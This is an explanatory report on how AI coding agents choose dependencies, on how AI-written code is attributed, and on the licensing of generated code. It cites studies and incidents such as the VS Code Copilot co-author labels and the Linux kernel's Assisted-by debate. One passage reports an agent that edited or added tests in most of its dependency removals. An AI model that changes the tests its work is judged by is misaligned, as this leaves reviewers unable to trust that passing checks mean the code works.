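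Attackers sometimes add malware to a package after publishing it. Jiang and colleagues examined 240 confirmed attacks on npm that used confusing names. Most of the packages were malicious on the day they appeared, but in 32 cases (13.3%) the attacker added the malware at least five days later. The researchers estimated the timing from each package's last update before its removal.

A waiting period makes a package manager ignore anything published in the last few days. A five-day wait that applied only to brand-new packages would have expired before those 32 attacks began. A wait that applies to every new version is safer because it also delays malicious updates to existing packages. The delay helps only if somebody finds the malware in the meantime. PyPI handles malware reports quickly, but someone has to file one first, and a package that few people have installed may attract no attention.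 A waiting period also holds back urgent security fixes, so companies need a way to make exceptions.

Turning off install scripts, as npm 12 does by default, removes one chance for a wrong package to run its code. Python developers can get a similar benefit by setting pip to accept only prebuilt files, which it does not do by default. Neither setting protects a developer who then imports the package.

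A sandbox limits the damage from a wrong package rather than preventing its installation. It is a closed-off environment where an agent can install and run packages without access to the developer's files, passwords or internal network. Jiang and colleagues describe sandboxes and malware scans as effective but say they take a lot of computing time, so they use names and metadata instead. The sandbox's protection ends when the code leaves it. If the agent's work passes its tests and the developer merges it, the wrong package goes into the product, where it may have access to real customer data.

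The remaining option is to have a person approve every new dependency, as Spracklen and colleagues advise. This worked at Softjourn, where an engineer noticed that a recommended project was only a few days old. It works less well if the reviewer sees only a package name and an approve button, since invented names tend to sound right. The reviewer would learn more from the package's age, its author and a link to it from the official documentation of a project the developer already trusts. The number of approval requests also matters, because false alarms wear reviewers out.

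People may trust a model's suggestions too readily. Hillah and colleagues cite an experiment with 47 participants in which programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, yet believed it was more secure. With a coding agent, package approval also has to happen outside the agent's control, such as in an internal registry to which it has no write access.

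## When the packages are real, which ones and which versions do models choose?

A package can exist, contain no malware and still be a poor choice. The model may pick a version with a flaw that the maintainers fixed in a later release years ago, or recommend the same library to so many developers that one compromise reaches them all. Sometimes it writes the function itself instead of using the package, and later security notices about the package don't cover that code.

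### Why models suggest old versions

A model that doesn't look up current versions has no information about releases after its training cutoff. It also usually suggests something older than the newest version in its training data, because a version released three years before the cutoff has had time to spread through tutorials, forum answers and dependency files, where one from the last month hardly appears.

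Researchers keep finding flaws in software after its release. Maintainers normally fix a flaw in a new version and publish an advisory, a notice that names the package and the affected versions. Many flaws also get a CVE number, an identifier in a public catalog of vulnerabilities. The old version stays in the registry unchanged, so anyone who installs it gets a flaw that attackers can read about.

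*Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models without tools on 1,000 Python questions from Stack Overflow, asking for a version number beside each import. Each model's median version was released 9 to 31 months before that model's training data ended. Qwen3.5-397B had the newest data, up to January 2026, but its median version dated from June 2023. The models also tended to choose the same versions. For `requests`, 75% of the version numbers they gave were 2.31.0, although the package has had more than 50 releases.

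Depending on the model, 37 to 56% of the answers involved at least one version with a known vulnerability. Between 72 and 91% of those vulnerabilities were public before the model's training data ended. Asking the models to avoid vulnerable versions lowered the share of affected answers by at most 2.2 percentage points, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 the share rose by 4.3 points. Listing a suitable version of each library in the prompt lowered the share to between 11 and 28%.

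These rates are probably too high for everyday work, because the researchers only used libraries with at least one recorded vulnerability. When a model gave no version, they assumed the latest release as of February 2026 and counted any vulnerability in that release. This probably explains why Django 6.0.1 tops their list of vulnerable choices, even though it came out after most of the models' training data ended.

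About 11% of the version numbers did not match any published release. For example, several models suggested `opencv-python` 4.8.0, but the real releases have a fourth number, as in 4.8.0.76. A nonexistent version number makes the install fail, but it is less dangerous than an invented package name because only a package's owners can publish new versions of it.

### Agents and people on GitHub

Coding agents can run tools and usually work in projects that already have dependencies. In *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026) compared 33,596 pull requests that agents opened on GitHub, taken from the AIDev dataset, with 6,618 opened by people. All the pull requests came from 2,807 popular projects. The researchers checked whether each dependency version that an agent or person added or updated to had a vulnerability that was already public at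 the time.

| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Dependency changes | 53,277 | 63,785 |
| Additions and updates | 37,574 | 40,110 |
| Chose a version with a known vulnerability | 924 (2.46%) | 659 (1.64%) |
| Of these, a patched version was available | 86.6% | 83.3% |
| Of these, the fix required a new major version | 36.8% | 12.9% |
| Vulnerabilities fixed | 826 | 1,975 |

Agents chose a vulnerable version about one and a half times as often as people, though both did so rarely. The agents' choices were also harder to fix. They needed an upgrade to a new major version almost three times as often as people's choices did. The major version is the first part of a version number such as 2.31.0, and a change to it means the new release may break code written for the old one. This result fits the idea that agents pick older versions.

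Agents may also struggle to change a project's source code when an upgrade requires it. *Update from Hell* (2026) tested agents on 203 real upgrades of this kind, and they often fixed some of the affected files but missed others.

The bottom row of the table may make agents look worse than they are. Agents introduced 98 more vulnerabilities than they fixed, while people fixed 1,316 more than they introduced. But human pull requests averaged almost ten dependency changes each, compared with 1.6 for agents, so the two groups were probably doing different work. If a team leaves its security upgrades to people, for example, people will account for more of the fixes. The vulnerabilities people introduced were also more often critical than those agents introduced (23.3% against 12.0%).

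Even the number of changes is uncertain. Twist and Zhang (2025), in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 26,760 agent pull requests in four languages from the same dataset and found only 2,128 new dependencies. The percentages from Singla and colleagues imply about 24,000. Singla and colleagues covered more languages, but most of the gap probably comes from how the two teams extracted dependencies from the files. The comparison between agents and people is more reliable than either total because the same method was used for both groups.

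### When agents look up the version

The most recent evidence on live lookup comes from Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*. They wrote 60 tasks that didn't mention any dependency and ran each one three times with two agents. Claude Code used the model Claude Opus 5.5, while OpenCode used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The table shows how often the runs that declared the expected package did so in a way that ruled out its latest release.

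| Source of packages | Opus 5.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions | 100% | 100% |
| Maven (Java) | 20% | 63% |
| Cargo (Rust) | 12% | 8% |
| Go modules | 10% | 13% |
| npm | 0% | 0% |
| PyPI | 0% | 0% |
| All | 29% | 39% |

The agents did well on npm and PyPI because they mostly added packages with commands that fetch the latest release. GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated builds and tests, has no such command. Developers type the version of each reusable build step into a file, and both agents filled in the versions from memory. For one step, they wrote `v4` when the latest release was v7.0.1.

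Without GitHub Actions, the overall rates fall to 10% for Opus and 22% for DeepSeek. An outdated version isn't necessarily vulnerable. A label like `v4` usually follows the newest release in the v4 series, so code that uses it may still receive security fixes. The models also chose some old versions deliberately, such as one that suited the version of Go on the machine.

Outdated versions are therefore largely a solved problem when the install command looks up the version, but less so when the agent has to decide to check. Opus checked Maven's registry in 24 of 30 runs and DeepSeek in 14. DeepSeek twice used a search service with out-of-date results, and once it saw the latest version but chose an older one "for predictability".

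YUL, the researchers' own tool, checks each version before the agent can save it, rejects outdated ones and suggests the latest. Among runs with an outdated version, 93% of Opus's and 96% of DeepSeek's ended on the latest release with YUL. DeepSeek sometimes treated the correction as a possible attack because it didn't recognize the suggested version, and in one run it output "v7 doesn't exist."

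However, always taking the latest release conflicts with a waiting period for new versions. A reasonable compromise is to take the newest version that has passed the waiting period, unless a later one contains an urgent fix. Identifying urgent fixes requires checking advisories as well as version numbers, which YUL does not do. Sharma and colleagues describe another tool, by Bagmar and Saraf, that blocks pip from installing versions with known vulnerabilities, but it does not check versions that an agent writes to a file.

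### The same few libraries

Models also favor well-known libraries. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) gave eight models 525 Python tasks and asked them to use an external library without naming one. Models used NumPy, a popular library for numerical work, in 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solutions did not use it. Each model used only 32 to 39 different libraries, but this is weak evidence of a narrow range because the reference solutions used only 34.

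In new projects, the preferences can be much stronger. In *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) asked Claude Code 2,430 open-ended questions in four small starter projects. Claude Code chose GitHub Actions in 94% of its picks for automated builds and Stripe in 91% of its picks for payments. Many of the picks in the study are services rather than packages. Ong and Vikati's company, Amplifying, sells this kind of benchmark to toolmakers.

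Agents in established projects choose a wider range of libraries. The 2,128 new dependencies that Twist and Zhang counted included 1,119 different libraries, though much of this variety came from a few pull requests that set up whole projects. Existing code still narrows the choice, since a new library has to work with it.

Models' preferences for certain libraries could reinforce themselves. *Rethinking Technology Stack Selection with AI Coding Proficiency* (2025) found that models write better code for some libraries than for direct competitors, which gives developers a practical reason to use those libraries. The code those developers write may then become training data for the next models.

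Suppose 1,000 projects need to read dates, and ten libraries can do it. An attacker who takes over one library reaches 100 projects if they are spread evenly, but 900 if models have steered that many to the same library. The average across the ten libraries is 100 in both cases, but attackers can target the most popular one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) argues that individually harmless suggestions can create a risk when everyone follows them.

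Popularity also has a security benefit, because more people use and examine a popular library and may notice a compromise sooner. A little-known alternative with one tired maintainer could be easier to take over. Concentration therefore increases the worst-case damage from a compromise without necessarily making one more likely. None of these studies measured its effect on actual attacks.

### When the model writes the function itself

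Sometimes an agent adds no package. In the tests by Sharma and colleagues, Opus 5.5 finished 21 of the 30 npm runs without declaring any dependency, although the researchers had written each task around a popular package. Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses* reports that custom code rose from 11% of Claude Code's picks with Sonnet 4.5 to 21.4% with the newer Fable 5. For caching (storing results for reuse), the share rose from 0 to 57%. Some of these picks may be misclassified. When Ong and Vikati checked 50 custom picks from the earlier round by hand, about 80% were actually custom code.

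Code written by an agent can often replace a package. Singla and Davis (2026), in *Software Supply Chains are Dead*, had an agent replace nine JavaScript packages, each in 20 different projects, with local code that covered only what the project used. Across the 180 cases, 99.8% of the projects' own checks still passed, and in 166 cases every check passed. The failures tended to involve fine details, such as how the package `semver` handles prerelease versions. The replacements exposed 93% fewer functions on average than the original packages. Removing a package also removes the need for its dependencies and prevents a malicious update from arriving through it.

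Passing tests are less reassuring if the agent can edit the tests. In *Agentic Dependency Transformations*, Kitada, Higo and Kula (2026) told an agent to remove the dependencies of Flask, a Python web framework. The agent edited or added tests in 57 of 64 removals. Of the 52 packages it removed directly, it rewrote the necessary functions for 13 and copied the source code into the project for another 13. Copying keeps any flaws the package had at the time, and both methods can raise licensing questions.

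The project may also end up with several versions of the same function. In *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) had agents work through series of five related tasks in existing projects. By the fifth task, 50.8% of the series contained logic that an agent had rewritten instead of calling the existing function. The agents had read nearly all of their own earlier code, so they were not simply failing to find it. If the duplicated logic has a flaw, somebody has to fix it in every copy.

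### A small parser with a flaw

Suppose the shop's script has to read lines such as `USD,1.08` from the bank's file. A library for this exists, but the agent writes its own function:

```python
def read_rate(line):
    currency, text = line.split(",")
    rate = float(text)
    if rate <= 0:
        raise ValueError("bad rate")
    return currency, rate
```

The function rejects zero and negative rates, and it passes its tests. But Python's `float` also accepts the text `nan` ("not a number"), and `nan <= 0` is false, so the function accepts `USD,nan`. Every price the script multiplies by that rate becomes `nan` too. A checkout that blocks orders above a certain total would let such an order through, because `nan` is never greater than the limit.

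Suppose the library has the same flaw and a researcher reports it six months later. The maintainers add a check that the rate is a finite number, release a new version and publish an advisory. In a shop that imported the library, a scanner matches the advisory to the version in the lockfile. An update tool such as Dependabot can then open a pull request that changes one line.

The shop with its own function gets no warning from the scanner, because the library isn't in its lockfile and wouldn't be in an ordinary inventory of its packages. The fix is just as short, but somebody has to read the advisory, remember that the shop has similar code and find every copy of it.

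But if an attacker had taken over the library and published malware, the shop with its own function would have been safe. That function might also have avoided the flaw. None of these studies measured how often rewritten functions repeat known flaws in the libraries they replace, so it is hard to say which risk is generally greater.

For a function this small, writing it locally is reasonable if someone reviews it and tests it with bad input. A comment naming the library it replaces would help maintainers watch for relevant advisories, and Singla and Davis recommend keeping such a record. For encryption or a complicated file format that strangers can upload, the library is usually the better choice. Mistakes in that kind of code are harder to spot, and a library's users and maintainers can find and fix them for everyone.

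## Can anyone tell which code a model wrote?

When a library turns out to have a flaw, a maintainer may want to find every function that an agent wrote instead of using that library. Git cannot produce that list because it records who committed each line, not who or what wrote it. Developers can identify some model-written code by labeling their commits, using tools that log an agent's edits as it works, or running a detector on the finished code. All three methods miss a lot of model-written code, and labels and detectors sometimes attribute a person's code to a model.

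### What a commit records

A Git commit has two name fields, one for the author of the change and one for the person who added it to the project. Git copies the names from settings on the developer's computer and does not check them. If a developer asks an agent for the `read_rate` function and commits the result, both fields normally contain the developer's name. The command `git blame`, which finds the last commit to change each line, then shows the developer's name beside every line of the function.

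Many projects also require a Signed-off-by line, in which contributors certify that they have the right to submit the code. Morrison, who proposes tying commits to verified identities, points out that this line "is whatever the committer types." A cryptographic signature on the commit is harder to fake, but it only shows whose key signed the change, not whether the key's owner typed it. Commits have no standard field for recording the model, the prompt or the web pages the model read.

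Model-written code is easier to identify when an agent opens the pull request from its own account, and researchers rely on traces like this to collect examples of agents' work. Code that a developer generated privately and submitted under their own name has no such trace. Some of the "human" pull requests in comparisons like the one by Singla and colleagues may therefore contain model-written code, which would make agents and people look more alike than they are.

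### How the trail goes cold

Many agents keep a session log on the developer's computer, so the evidence that an agent wrote `read_rate` is often complete at first. Ordinary development work then separates the code from that log.

The developer might notice that the function accepts `nan` and rewrite the fourth of its six lines. The model wrote the other five, but the commit does not show who wrote which. Before merging, the team may squash the pull request, which combines all its commits into one. If an agent wrote one of five original commits, the label crediting the agent either disappears or applies to all five. A colleague may later copy the file into another project, where Git starts a new history for it and records the colleague as the author.

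When a developer pastes code from a chat window, the editor receives only text, so the developer's computer has no log of where the code came from. Packages published on PyPI or npm usually do not include the Git history, so a user who wants to see the labels has to find the project's repository and hope that it matches the published version.

Eriksen could follow `react-codeshift` through 237 repositories because the invented name was easy to search for. Most generated code contains nothing so distinctive.

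### Co-author lines and the VS Code case

The simplest label is a line at the end of the commit message, such as `Co-authored-by`, which developers first used to credit human colleagues. Some coding agents, including Claude Code, add this line with their own name by default. It is easy to read and search for, but it applies to the whole commit rather than to particular lines of code, and anyone can add or delete it.

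In 2026, Microsoft's popular code editor VS Code credited Copilot, the company's coding assistant, as co-author of code that people had written themselves. The editor has a setting that adds this credit to a commit when Copilot helped with it. The setting was off by default when it appeared in March, according to It's FOSS's *Typical Microsoft! Turns Out VS Code Was Adding Copilot*. On April 16 the default changed from "off" to "all", according to Windows Central's *This could cost people their jobs*.

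Developers soon found the line on commits made without Copilot. One wrote in the project's GitHub discussion that it appeared even with the editor's AI features disabled. The forum thread *VS Code inserting 'Co-Authored-by Copilot' into commits regardless of usage* quotes the comment. The Decoder's *Microsoft caught sneaking "Co-Authored-by Copilot" into VS Code commits* reports that a product manager proposed the change and a senior engineer approved it without a description. Dmitriy Vasyura, the Microsoft developer responsible, admitted that the feature should not have run with AI turned off or labeled commits that involved no AI. He promised to restore the old default in version 1.119.

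The reports do not give the number of commits that were falsely labeled. Many of those labels are probably permanent, because correcting the message of a shared commit changes the identifiers of all the commits after it, and few teams will accept that disruption to fix one label. An employer who forbids AI tools could take a false label as proof that a developer used them.

The old default, which left the setting off, causes the opposite error because VS Code adds no line even when Copilot wrote the entire commit. Neither default identifies code that a developer pastes in from another company's model. A Copilot line in a commit from that spring is therefore weak evidence that Copilot was involved, and a missing line is even weaker evidence that no model was.

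### The Linux kernel tries a label and drops it

The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, have argued publicly and at length about how to label generated code. LWN, a news site that covers Linux development, described two early proposals from 2025. David Alan Gilbert wanted a `Generated-by` line for the output of any tool, including older programs that rewrite code by fixed rules. Sasha Levin preferred `Co-developed-by`, which the project already used for people.

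The Linux kernel project chose a new line for AI-assisted contributions, `Assisted-by`, followed by the names of the agent and model. *AI Coding Assistants*, a page in the kernel documentation, also forbids agents to add a Signed-off-by line, because only a human can legally make that certification. The person submitting the code must review all of it, check that it meets the license requirements and take full responsibility for it.

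Corbet (2026), who maintains the kernel's documentation, recalled two reasons for recording the model on each commit. If a court ruled against a particular model in a copyright case, the project could find the commits that might be affected. It could do the same if a model proved prone to a certain kind of security flaw. He would not guess whether either use would matter in practice.

Few commits carried the line at first. The table's first two counts come from LWN, the third from Corbet, and the last from Levin, as reported in Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026).

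| Kernel version | Commits with the label | Share of commits |
|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 31 | Not reported |
| 7.1 (commits waiting to go in) | 105 | Under 1% |
| 7.2 (first test version) | 706 | About 5% |
| 7.3 (up to the seventh test version) | About 1,850 | About 10% |

The counts cannot show whether developers used AI more from one version to the next or became more willing to admit it. Levin noted in the proposal that AI use was probably far more common than 10%, since many contributors did not know about the rule and others ignored it on purpose. TNW's *Torvalds joked that AI made Linux 7.3-rc2 this big, and nobody checked* adds that the guidelines exempted trivial uses. Corbet mentioned in July 2026 that at least one maintainer was deleting the labels before accepting patches, the proposed changes that kernel developers send by email.

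The project had no way to enforce the rule. One developer on the mailing list noted that contributors could simply deny using a model, and that even many signs of model use in a patch were not definite proof. Contributors also had a reason to leave out the label, because the kernel's guidance, according to TNW, let maintainers give tool-assisted patches a lower priority or reject them without a detailed review. Those who left it out were unlikely to get caught.

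That July, Brauner (2026) proposed shortening the label to `Assisted-by: LLM`, arguing that the model names gave AI companies free advertising and gave the project little information. Theodore Tso, in a message quoted by Carvalho Chehab (2026), objected that some developers use unreleased models whose names are secret. By August the shorter form was in the Linux kernel documentation. But both of Corbet's uses depend on knowing which model wrote the code, so the shorter label was useless for either.

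The label still helped with review, which is why Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior maintainers, wanted it. He did not mind what it said as long as it showed that a patch needed "to be evaluated differently" from one made only by a person. Jeff Layton wanted to drop the labeling requirement, since the data was unreliable and nobody had a clear purpose for it.

Layton's side won in October 2026, and Kroah-Hartman came to agree with it. The maintainers still wanted to know how contributors had made their patches, but suggested explaining this in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a blog post that quotes LWN's account of the decision, objects that nobody will now be able to tell readily whether a model introduced a given defect. By November the Linux kernel documentation no longer had a section on attribution, but it still banned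 agents from signing off.

The cover letter reaches the reviewer, so it serves Kroah-Hartman's purpose, but it isn't part of the Git history. Anyone investigating a flaw years later would have to search the mailing list archive and match emails to commits. LPAR is right that this makes tracing harder. But if as much code is AI-assisted as the maintainers suspect, a search for the old label would already have missed most of it.

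Debian, which distributes an operating system built around the Linux kernel, voted in August to allow AI-assisted contributions and make disclosure optional, according to TNW. Other projects forbid such contributions, some over copyright. Posch (2026) writes in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* that most open-source projects have banned or heavily restricted them, but gives no count. A ban has the same enforcement problem as a disclosure rule, and it gives people who use a model anyway a stronger reason to hide it.

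### Logging the edits as they happen

A tool that monitors the agent can record which code it wrote without relying on the developer to remember to disclose it. Git AI, an open-source extension to Git, does this. Each time a supported agent edits a file or runs a command, Git AI compares the files with their previous state and marks the new lines as AI-written. It marks the changes a developer makes between those steps as human. When the developer commits, Git AI combines these marks into a Git note, which is text attached to the commit but stored separately from the commit message.

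For the edited `read_rate`, the note would list lines 1 to 3 and 5 to 6 under the agent's session and give the agent, the model, the developer's name and a link to the conversation, which is the information the plain commit lost. Git AI also rewrites its notes when developers squash, reorder or copy commits, which would otherwise leave the notes behind. The tool has known gaps, including one for files renamed with Git's move command.

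Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, proposed *Agent Trace* as a shared format for such records so that tools from different companies could read each other's. It is not a program that creates the records. Morph's *Agent Trace* describes a record as a list of files, the conversations that changed each file, and the range of lines that came from each conversation. Every range is labeled human, AI, mixed or unknown. The record can also include a short fingerprint of the code, which helps tools find lines that have moved to another file.

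Both projects are still young. Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026), the consultancy's April assessment of the format, reported early interest from teams that wanted to trace agents' changes. It put the format in its "Assess" category, for technologies worth exploring but not yet recommended for adoption. Git AI has reached version 1.0 and, according to its website, is now part of OpenAI. It supports agents from several companies, so much of its value depends on OpenAI continuing to support competitors' agents.

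Such logs are probably the most accurate record available for code that a supported agent writes, but they are much less useful for other code. Under Git AI's rules, a function that a developer pastes from a chatbot's website would presumably count as human-written, because no agent reported writing it. Agent Trace's "unknown" label describes such code more accurately, provided that tools use it. A developer who does not want to disclose AI use can also choose not to install the tool.

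The records can also go missing. Git does not download notes by default when somebody copies a project, so people without the extension may never get them. According to a separate guide to *Git AI*, the notes record what a model wrote, but not why or how. That information is in the linked conversation, which is stored elsewhere and may be private or deleted.

Signing agents' commits is also harder in projects that exchange patches by email. In April, Blake (2026) withdrew a proposal to let agents add a signed line to kernel commits. The signature covered the exact state of the project's files, which has usually changed by the time a maintainer applies an emailed patch, so most signatures would have failed.

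### Guessing from the code itself

A detector needs no cooperation from the developer. It is usually a classifier trained on code labelled as human-written or model-written, and it looks for differences in naming, comments, how predictable each token is, and similar features. Short functions provide little evidence. Many programmers would write `read_rate` almost exactly as a model would, and the formatting tools that teams use remove some of the remaining differences.

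Hyunjae Suh and colleagues reported at a 2025 software engineering conference that existing detectors performed poorly and did not generalize well. Their own best classifier reached an F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, of 82.55 out of 100. Daniil Orel and colleagues then published the Droid collection, which has more than a million code samples in seven programming languages, including output from 43 models. They too found that detectors did badly on languages and kinds of code outside their training data. Most detectors also missed model-written code when simple prompts made it look more human, although training them on a small number of such examples largely fixed this.

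Model-written code is even harder to identify after a person edits it. If a developer has rewritten half of a model's function, neither "human" nor "AI" is a correct label. The Droid collection has a separate category for code with mixed authorship, but a developer who gets a "mixed" verdict still does not know which lines to check.

Even a fairly good detector makes too many mistakes to be used against individuals. Suppose it catches 90% of the functions a model wrote and wrongly flags 10% of the functions people wrote. In a project with 1,000 functions, of which a model wrote 100, it flags 90 of the model's functions and 90 human ones, so half of the functions it flags were written by people.

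The same detector can still give a good estimate for the project as a whole, because someone who knows its error rates can correct for them:

share written by a model = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

In the example, this is (18% − 10%) / (90% − 10%), or 10%, which is correct. But if a newer model writes in a different style and the detector catches only half of its functions, the flagged share falls to 14% and the formula gives 5%. Such estimates therefore go out of date as models change.

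### How much goes undisclosed

The best-known estimate of this kind appeared in *Science* in 2026. Simone Daniotti and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize AI-generated Python functions and ran it on more than 30 million GitHub commits by about 160,000 developers. They estimated that by around the end of 2024, models were writing 29% of the Python functions committed by developers in the United States. This method does not require developers to disclose their use of AI, but its reliability depends on the classifier's accuracy on real projects, where nobody knows for certain which functions a model wrote. The estimate also predates most of the growth in coding agents.

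In roughly the same period, developers seem to have rarely volunteered that they used AI. Tao Xiao and colleagues started from a sample of more than 250,000 GitHub repositories and looked for places where developers mentioned using generative AI. They found 1,292 such statements in 156 repositories. The two studies counted different things in different projects, so their results can't be combined to calculate the share of AI-written code that went undisclosed. But if models were writing about a quarter of new functions, most developers who used them didn't note it.

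Disclosure has probably become more common since then, because some agents now label their own commits. Counts of labeled commits therefore partly reflect which tools developers use. They include commits from agents that add a co-author line by default, but usually omit code from suggestions that a developer accepts line by line in an editor.

### Tracing flaws back to a model

The Vibe Security Radar, a project at the Georgia Institute of Technology, uses these labels to look for published vulnerabilities that began in AI-written code. Its researchers start with a public vulnerability, find the commit that fixed it, and trace the software's history back to the commit that introduced it. If that commit has a trace of an AI tool, such as a co-author line or an agent's email address, they investigate whether the tool's code caused the flaw. They counted 35 such vulnerabilities published in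 March 2026, up from six in January.

These flaws are in released software, so they are better evidence of harm than laboratory tests of what models might write. The researchers believe the true number is several times higher, because much AI-written code has no label. Some of the increase may come from better labeling or from the growing amount of code that agents write.

The count cannot show whether models write more flaws than people do, because the unlabeled code makes it uncertain how much code each wrote. Ranking tools by the number of vulnerabilities traced to them is equally risky, because a tool that always labels its code will look worse than one that never does. The false Copilot lines from the spring of 2026 could cause the opposite error. If a person introduced a flaw in one of those commits, a search by label would attribute the flaw to Copilot.

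### Judging the code instead

Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still leads its development, thinks the project shouldn't regulate which tools developers use. In the October debate, Laurent Pinchart, another kernel developer, argued that clear expectations about AI were still necessary even if some people ignored them. Torvalds answered that the project would not ban particular tools. He joked that it might as well forbid compilers and make developers prove they understand their programs by writing assembly code, the low-level instructions that compilers produce. Linuxiac reports that his concern is whether developers understand what they submit.

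Torvalds has a strong case when a reviewer has time to read the code properly. The `nan` flaw in `read_rate` is equally dangerous whoever wrote it, and the same test will find it. Labels can do harm if reviewers relax when they see a human name. Labels also become less informative as more developers use AI, since a warning on nearly every patch does not help a maintainer decide which to read first.

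But reviewers seldom have that much time, and they have always used what they know about the author to decide where to look. A long, tidy patch used to be some evidence that its author had thought about the problem, but a model can now produce one in a minute for someone who does not understand it. This was Kroah-Hartman's original argument for the label, and the maintainers kept the useful part of it by asking contributors to explain how they made their patches.

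Automated review may reduce the need for such signals. Posch reports that kernel developers have secured a budget for reviewing patches with Meta's models, and that they run several models on each patch to filter out false findings. If every patch gets the same checks, reviewers have less reason to sort patches by author. But the reviewing models may miss the same kinds of mistakes that the writing models make, and testing for this would require reliable authorship records.

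Searching the code for a known flaw often works better than searching for labels. If a model tends to write number checks that let `nan` through, a team can search all of its code for that pattern, and will also find copies that lost their labels and faulty checks that people wrote. Labels are more useful when the flaw has no searchable pattern, because even an incomplete list of the model's commits gives the team somewhere to start.

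## Does generated code carry other people's licenses?

If a court ruled against a model's developer in a copyright case, a project that had used the model would need to know whether its generated code copied someone's work and, if so, what the work's license required. The project might also find that nobody owned the rest of that code. Researchers can measure copying, but license obligations and ownership are legal questions.

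### What a license asks for

Authors automatically own the copyright in original code they write, and other people need permission to copy it. An open-source license grants that permission in advance, with conditions. The most common condition is attribution. In *Doe v. GitHub, Inc.*, Judge Miller (2026) describes attribution as including a copy of the license, with the author's name and copyright notice, in any copy or derivative of the code.

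Permissive licenses such as MIT and Apache 2.0 require little more than keeping the copyright and license notices. Copyleft licenses such as the GPL also require sharing derived works, including their source code. The LGPL is milder, since a closed program can use an LGPL library, but modified versions of the library must stay under the LGPL.

A company that ships an MIT-licensed function without its notice has broken the license, although adding a text file with the notice usually fixes the problem. If the function is under the GPL, the company may have to publish its own source code or remove the function. The GPL's sharing requirement applies when a company distributes the code, so one that only runs a script on its own server normally doesn't have to share the source.

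Copyright protects the way an author expressed something, not the idea or the behavior. If an agent writes a currency parser that does the same job as a GPL-licensed one, but in its own way, the GPL does not apply to the new parser. Many short functions also contain too little original expression for copyright to protect.

### How a model loses the notice

A model can reproduce passages it has memorized from its training data. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) loosely defines memorization as placing unusually high probability on specific sequences from the training data. The definition includes close variants, such as a passage with a comma changed to a semicolon.

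A license notice usually appears at the top of a file, which may be hundreds of lines above a given function, or in a separate file. A model can therefore reproduce the function without the notice. Models memorize common passages most readily, but *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* (2025) also found memorized snippets that were unique.

Some model developers try to avoid the worst legal trouble by leaving copyleft code out of the training data. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) reports that the BigCode project kept 6.4 terabytes of permissively licensed code from a collection of more than 102 terabytes. But automated license detection can mistake copyleft code for permissive code and vice versa, and the same code may appear in several places under different licenses. A filter that checks only a project's license can miss a GPL file pasted into a project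 labeled MIT. *Do LLMs Provide Links to Code Similar to what they Generate?* (2025) cites a study that found license inconsistencies in every training dataset it examined. Even a perfect filter would not remove the attribution requirements of permissive licenses.

### LiCoEval

In *CodeIPPrompt*, an early benchmark, every model tested reproduced licensed code. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2024) argued in *LiCoEval* that reproduction alone is not a violation, because open-source authors want people to reuse their code, so they instead tested whether a model that copies a function can provide the correct license.

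That meant separating copies from coincidences. They borrowed a legal idea, "striking similarity," which means a resemblance so close that it rules out independent creation. To turn it into numbers, they used WizardCoder, a model with public training data, and asked it to complete 10,000 functions from that data and 10,000 that it had almost certainly never seen. They then looked for features that appeared only in the first group and settled on four conditions:

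- The original function's body is longer than 10 lines.
- Its cyclomatic complexity, which counts the separate paths through the code, is above 3.
- The text similarity is above 0.6 on at least one of three measures.
- At least one comment is identical.

Only 24 of the 20,000 completions met all four criteria, and all 24 were of functions from the training data. A second round with two models produced 33 more, again all of functions from the training data. Five developers and three software lawyers then judged the 33 pairs without knowing where they came from, and on average they ruled out independent creation in 32.

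The full benchmark contains 4,187 Python functions from files with a clear license. The researchers gave each model the text before a function's body, including the function's name and description, and had it generate the body. If the result was strikingly similar to the original, they asked the model for the original's license.

| Model | Strikingly similar | Share of functions | Correct license | Correct copyleft license |
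|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codestral 22B | 91 | 2.17% | 73% | 0 of 4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84 | 2.01% | 69% | 2 of 5 |
| GPT-4o | 47 | 1.12% | 74% | 0 of 6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 41 | 0.98% | 59% | 0 of 2 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 37 | 0.88% | 0% | 0 of 1 |
| Qwen2 7B | 20 | 0.48% | 95% | No cases |
| StarCoder2 15B | 13 | 0.31% | 23% | No cases |
| GLM-4 9B | 0 | 0% | No cases | No cases |

The other six models fell between 0.02% and 0.69%. Xu and colleagues stress how badly models identify copyleft licenses, but only 25 of the 435 copies across all 14 models, or 6%, were of copyleft code. Copyleft functions made up 27% of the benchmark, so models were about six times as likely to copy a permissive function as a copyleft one. Filtering of training data may explain this. The researchers credit StarCoder2's careful filter for its lack of copyleft copies, but Qwen2 also had none, and it produced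 more copies overall.

These rates don't apply to everyday work. The benchmark makes copying more likely because it favors widely copied code and its prompts contain the original author's own words. Half of its functions come from files that appear in at least 54 projects. The strict standard, however, lowers the measured rates. One completion matched 88% of a 27-line function but did not count, because the code was too simple and had no matching comment. A model that leaves out comments would score zero however much it copied. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and nobody seems to have published comparable figures for today's leading ones.

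### Common code and reworded code

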